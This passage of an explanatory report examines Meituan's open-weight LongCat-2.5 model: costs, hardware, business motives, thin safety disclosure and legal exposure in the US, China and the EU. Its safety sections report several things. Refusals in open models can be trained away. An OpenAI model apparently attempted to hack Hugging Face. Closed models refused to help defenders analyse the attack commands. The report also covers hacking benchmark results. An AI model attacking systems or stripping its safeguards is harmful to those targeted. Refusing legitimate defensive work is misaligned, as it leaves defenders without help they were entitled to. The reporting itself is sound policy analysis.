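Franzen's more practical suggestion is to use LongCat-2.5 for as much of the work as it can handle and reserve premium models for harder jobs. If a team has reliable tests, it can give each task to LongCat-2.5 once and pass only the failures to GPT-6 Astra. At the rates above, the average bill would be $0.14 + (61.5% × $6.50) ≈ $4.13 per task, compared with $6.50 for sending everything to GPT-6 Astra. That saves more than a third, but the tasks LongCat-2.5 fails are probably longer and more expensive than average, which would make the real saving smaller.

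### What it takes to run the weights

The table shows how much memory the weights need at three levels of precision, and how many 141 GB Nvidia H20 chips would hold them. Servers usually contain eight chips, so the chip counts are rounded up to multiples of eight.

| Precision | Memory for 1.6 trillion parameters | H20 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 3.2 TB | 24 |
| 8 bits | 1.6 TB | 16 |
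| 4 bits | 0.8 TB | 8 |

The 8-bit figure matches a blog post by the vendor Build Fast with AI, which says 16 H20 chips are enough for LongCat-2.0. That count must refer to the 141 GB version of the H20, because 16 of the older 96 GB chips hold only about 1.5 TB. LMSYS recommended at least eight H20s for the 8-bit version of LongCat-Flash, which is about a third of the size.

A real 4-bit copy would need somewhat more than 0.8 TB because Meituan's W4A4 method compresses only the experts to 4 bits. If LongCat-2.5 has the same dimensions as LongCat-2.0, the experts hold about 1.47 trillion parameters. With the rest at 8 bits, the total would be about 0.9 TB, which still fits on eight chips. But W4A4 relies on hardware that multiplies 4-bit integers, as 杨 notes, and the H20 lacks such hardware, so 4-bit weights would save memory there without giving the full gain in speed.

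Besides the memory for the weights, each user's conversation needs memory for its own stored keys and values. DeepSeek's V3 model stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. If LongCat-2.5 is equally compact, a million-token conversation takes about 44 GB (1,000,000 tokens × 38 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes). Sixteen H20s have about 650 GB left after loading the 8-bit weights, which is enough for at most 14 such conversations, or nearly 300 agents with records of 50,000 tokens each.

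Meituan's sample deployment is much bigger. If the doubtful figure of 194 Ascend chips is right, the chips have at least 12.4 TB of memory in total, so Meituan presumably designed the setup to serve many users at high speed, not to show the minimum hardware needed to run the model.

In its model card for LongCat-2.0, Meituan directs GPU owners to a guide for the serving software SGLang, and owners of NPUs, a class of AI chips that includes Huawei's, to a version called SGLang-FluentLLM. LongCat-2.5 probably runs much the same way, but the serving software also has to turn images into tokens. A team should check that its version of SGLang supports this before renting hardware.

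### When self-hosting pays

At an illustrative price of $3 an hour each, renting 16 H20s costs a company $1,152 a day, whether or not anyone uses them. At 14 cents per task, the same money buys about 8,400 tasks from Meituan. To break even, the company would have to run that many tasks a day on its own chips, which means generating almost 4,900 tokens a second, day and night, as well as reading all the input. At Meituan's probable regular prices, the break-even point falls to about 3,400 tasks a day. Neither break-even figure counts the cost of engineers or spare machines.

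Few companies have that much work for a single model, and most have much less at night than during the day. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to run LongCat-2.5 privately unless a company already owns suitable chips that would otherwise stand idle. A company has better reasons if it must keep its code on its own network, wants to train the model further, or needs a version nobody can withdraw or reprice. Franzen also treats private deployment as a different calculation from using the API. Few people seem to have tried running the older model, LongCat-2.0, privately. The Hugging Face page for its main version showed 1,479 downloads in one month, and many of those may have been automated or partial.

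A third option is to pay an outside host. The MIT License allows any company to sell access to LongCat-2.5 without Meituan's agreement, and competition from these hosts would limit how far Meituan could raise its prices. There is little sign of such competition so far. modelcompare.dev lists Meituan as the only provider of LongCat-2.0, although Tabbit also mentions AtlasCloud, on OpenRouter. The November coverage of LongCat-2.5 describes only Meituan's service and the download.

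Tabbit reports that LongCat-2.0 wrote a median of 29 tokens a second on OpenRouter in July. At that speed, the 50,000 tokens in the example would take about half an hour. The model also made errors in 0.9% of its tool calls, which gives a 30% chance of at least one error over 40 calls. A good harness would catch these errors and retry the calls. LongCat-2.5 may be faster and make fewer errors, given its 4-bit serving and additional training.

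### Why a delivery company gives its model away

Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, said in August that the company would not become a "token factory". 秦 quotes him as saying, in the same argument, that AI has lasting value if it enters real workflows, solves real problems and becomes stable infrastructure. For Meituan, that means improving the experience of customers and merchants and making the company more efficient.

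The clearest example is Miaoshou (妙手), a tool based on LongCat models that helps merchants run their businesses. It interprets industry figures and a brand's own rules, and can carry out tasks in other software if the merchant authorises it. Tea-drink chains including Guming and Yihetang already use it to analyse sales, manage shops and find new customers.

秦 also describes a Meituan demonstration of such work, in which LongCat-2.5 built a profit table for a brand's sales channels and found that sales had grown by 23.2% while channel profit had fallen by 1.7%. The model then recommended how to divide resources between the channels, taking into account repeat purchases, unsold stock and the value of clearance sales. If such advice keeps a chain on Meituan's platform, it could be worth much more to Meituan than the few cents it would earn from tokens.

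In *骑手背后的美团，悄悄跑通了万亿大模型*, the DoNews columnist 摩尔观察 (2026) argues that Meituan's deliveries give it messy, realistic data that other companies lack. Meituan handles tens of millions of orders a day. At lunchtime, a few square kilometres of Beijing can have hundreds of riders and thousands of orders, and the system has to replan routes in milliseconds when a restaurant runs late or a lift breaks down.

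This is a weak explanation for a model of this size. A language model that writes 29 tokens a second can't plan routes in milliseconds, and the columnist concedes that small models are good enough for common situations. The column is more convincing when it suggests that a coding agent with a long context window could help Meituan's engineers change and test the delivery system's code faster, since that system has perhaps millions of lines of code. This fits LongCat-2.5's training, which included coding tasks from inside the company.

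Meituan could have built a model for these reasons without releasing its weights. According to 杨, the team says it chose the MIT License to make the model easier to adopt and to encourage people to use, modify and redistribute it. The team also describes Chinese chips as a long-term investment that depends on chipmakers, software developers and users working together.

Meituan has a practical interest in that cooperation because each chipmaker that supports LongCat gives it another possible supplier and some bargaining power over the current one. Huawei, Moore Threads and MetaX support LongCat-2.0. Publishing a model of this size probably also helps Meituan hire.

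Releasing the weights also costs Meituan little, because hardly anyone else can run the model more cheaply. Meituan still sells tokens, and in August it offered packages of 50 million for $4.90, according to Tabbit. These low prices may not last, because Meituan doesn't depend on selling tokens and has less reason to keep subsidising them if its main business comes under pressure.

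## What safety and legal questions does the release raise?

Meituan has said very little about how LongCat-2.5 behaves when someone tries to misuse it. 智东西 reports that the specialist models covered "safety defence" (安全防御) but doesn't explain the term, which could mean refusing to help with crimes, ignoring hostile instructions hidden in a web page, or both. Meituan's measures against reward gaming don't address misuse by users.

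The launch reports give no results from tests of misuse, hacking ability or refusals, so Meituan either published none or gave them little prominence. The LongCat-2.0 model card has scores on ten benchmarks, none of which measures safety. It warns that Meituan has not evaluated the model for every possible use and that performance varies between languages. It also says that developers should check accuracy, safety and fairness before using the model in sensitive settings, and that they and their users are responsible for obeying the law.

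Meituan used to disclose more. Its 2025 model card for LongCat-Flash-Chat included scores for harmful content, crime, misinformation and privacy.

### Limits on hacking in rival models

Two Chinese rivals announced safety measures within days of Meituan's launch. One of them, Moonshot, said on 24 October that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training texts and reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

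The filtered model failed twice as often but still succeeded about four times in five. Moonshot says the filtered model is still better at such attacks than the previous Kimi.

Tencent introduced Hy4 on 4 November and said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). The company left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, but kept tasks about finding and fixing flaws. Tencent's own testers found no sign of increased hacking risk and concluded that Hy4 would not make harmful biological experiments much easier. The company promised to publish a safety report with the weights, InternetUA reported in *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026). The release date for both was still unknown on 15 November, according to Techkoll's *Tencent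 och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026).

A purely defensive model is hard to make because finding a flaw is the first step in both fixing and exploiting it. Still, Moonshot has published a before-and-after score, and Tencent has at least described its tests.

The launch coverage of LongCat-2.5 mentions no similar limit. Meituan released the weights five days after Tencent's announcement, so it would have had good reason to advertise one, and it probably did nothing comparable.

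A test of LongCat-2.5's hacking ability would be useful because a similar open model has done well on one. Willison (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's security researchers, who tried GLM-5.3 in September on 100 tasks that required exploiting flaws in programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier GLM-5.2 never succeeded. LongCat-2.5 is about level with GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so it may have similar hacking skills. But GLM's ability appeared from one version to the next, which suggests that general coding scores are a poor guide to hacking ability.

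### After the weights are public

A company that hosts a model can look for suspicious requests, close accounts, correct faults and withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that anyone with enough computing power can use open weights however they like, including for cyberattacks. Meituan could delete LongCat-2.5 from Hugging Face, but people who had already downloaded it could keep it and pass it on.

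Users can also train away a model's refusals. In June, a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Techkoll, citing The Decoder, reports that safety filters in open models are easy to remove.

Refusals are fragile because training a model to refuse leaves most of its knowledge in place. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained small models on data after filtering out text about biological threats. The models resisted 300 million tokens of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt.

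The method may work less well for hacking, which relies on ordinary programming skills. Moonshot's score of 81% after filtering is consistent with that.

The size of LongCat-2.5 limits who can misuse a private copy. Renting enough chips to run it could cost over $1,000 a day, which rules out most amateurs but not an organised criminal group or a government.

The harm added by the release also depends on which models attackers already have. GLM-5.3 was already available, so LongCat-2.5 probably adds little for an attacker working in a terminal. Its ability to read screenshots could help attackers more, for example in operating software that has no text commands. No published test has measured this.

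### The case for releasing them

Refusals can also hinder people defending against an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face. According to Techkoll's summary of an account by Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, closed American models such as Claude refused to analyse the attack commands, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to interpret its logs instead. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the incident to argue that closed models are not inherently safer.

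Wei's headline overstates the Chinese model's role, since interpreting logs is only part of stopping an attack. But defenders have to examine the same commands that attackers use, and a model often can't distinguish their requests. The provider of a closed model could give verified defenders a less restricted version, though arranging this during an attack could take too long.

Yao favours a mix of open and closed models. He argues that openness lets more people use AI for defence, but that attack and defence are harder to separate in biology than in cybersecurity. This is a reason to judge each of a model's abilities separately. LongCat-2.5's skill at repairing programs could help many small software teams find flaws in their own code, while detailed help with dangerous experiments would have far fewer legitimate users.

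Open weights also let outside researchers examine the model's internal calculations, repeat a test on the same version years later, and publish the results without depending on Meituan for access. Some testing doesn't require the weights, because outsiders can send questions to a hosted model.

British and American government institutes have tested two other Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed a full simulated attack on a network in one of ten attempts. The Decoder notes in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the simulated network had no active defenders. In a separate set of 41 tasks, neither model produced a full exploit, while leading American models succeeded in 20. A similar study of LongCat-2.5 would tell users far more than the cautions in Meituan's model card.

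Open weights also free users from depending on a single supplier. The US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and told OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). A company abroad that relied on such a model could lose access. A downloaded copy of LongCat-2.5 would keep working after a similar decision by the US or Chinese government, although the law might still forbid its use.

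The benefits of releasing LongCat-2.5 probably outweigh the added risk if it is no better at hacking than open models already available. Meituan could have made that case much better by publishing a test of the model's hacking ability.

### The position in the United States

In July 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accused Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of "illicit" distillation from its models. Meituan was not among them. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. The coverage of LongCat-2.5 doesn't connect Meituan with that accusation, so it is probably not one of the six, but a buyer can confirm this in the agencies' advisory.

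In October, the Department of Homeland Security disclosed an order against DeepSeek. Civilian agencies of the federal government have to stop buying the company's technology and take it off the systems that the order covers, even if another company supplied it. The order applies to DeepSeek and its affiliates, not to Chinese models in general. As of 9 November, Franzen had found no public federal restriction on procurement or use that named Meituan or LongCat-2.5.

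If the government ever issued a similar order against Meituan, an American contractor couldn't avoid the rule on other suppliers by running the downloaded weights on its own servers. Such decisions can come quickly. According to Franzen, the US defence secretary announced on 27 February that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and formalised the decision four days later. Suppliers to the US government should therefore check the current rules before each bid.

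### Possible limits from Beijing

China could also restrict future LongCat releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

In mid-October, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software, and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws automatically, according to InternetUA. If the final rules treated a capable coding model as such a tool, publishing its weights on an American website could count as an export. Such rules would affect LongCat-2.5's successors more than LongCat-2.5, whose weights are already abroad.

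### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers companies based elsewhere that make a general-purpose model available in the EU, including as a free download. These companies must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if the weights and basic information about the model's design and use are public.

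The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, LongCat-2.0's pretraining alone took:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁵

LongCat-2.5 is probably above the threshold. The estimate is only barely over it and could easily be off by more than 1%, but Meituan used more than 35 trillion tokens, and the formula leaves out some of the computation in attention. If LongCat-2.5 started from the older model's weights, the computation used to train that model counts towards the total, and each further trillion tokens adds about 3% of the threshold.

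In that case, Meituan has to notify the European Commission, test the model for systemic risks (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Meituan also needs a representative in the EU. It can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The launch reports mention neither a notification to the Commission nor a summary of the training content. Meituan may have dealt with both without press coverage, but if it hasn't, it could be fined.

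Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts LongCat-2.5 generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For LongCat-2.5, that would mean training on about 12 trillion more tokens. Separate rules can still apply to the finished product, for instance if it screens job applicants.

### Hosted API or downloaded weights?

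Meituan's API and the downloaded weights carry different risks:

| | Meituan's API | Downloaded weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and screenshots | Go to Meituan | Stay with the user or a chosen host |
| Monitoring for misuse | Meituan can do it | Only whoever runs the model can do it |
| Changes to the model | Meituan can correct or withdraw it | The user decides |
| If Meituan's service is blocked | Access ends | The copy still works |

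Before sending private code to the API, a company should find out where and for how long Meituan stores the code, and whether it uses that code to train models.

Running the weights privately solves that problem. In October, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, recommended Western models for cybersecurity work. An expert quoted in Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) replied that data isolation, access permissions and how a company deploys a model matter more than the model's origin. Neither source is neutral, since OpenAI sells a competing product and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.

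The expert is right about data, but isolating the model doesn't make the code it writes safe. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with serious flaws when the request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike didn't show that this was deliberate, and the result may not apply to LongCat-2.5. A team could check by giving LongCat-2.5 the same coding tasks with and without such topics.

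The sample code in the LongCat-2.0 model card turns on a setting that lets the loading software run code from the model's Hugging Face page. If LongCat-2.5 requires the same setting, a company should review that code, keep a copy of the reviewed version, and load the model on a machine without access to passwords or customer data.
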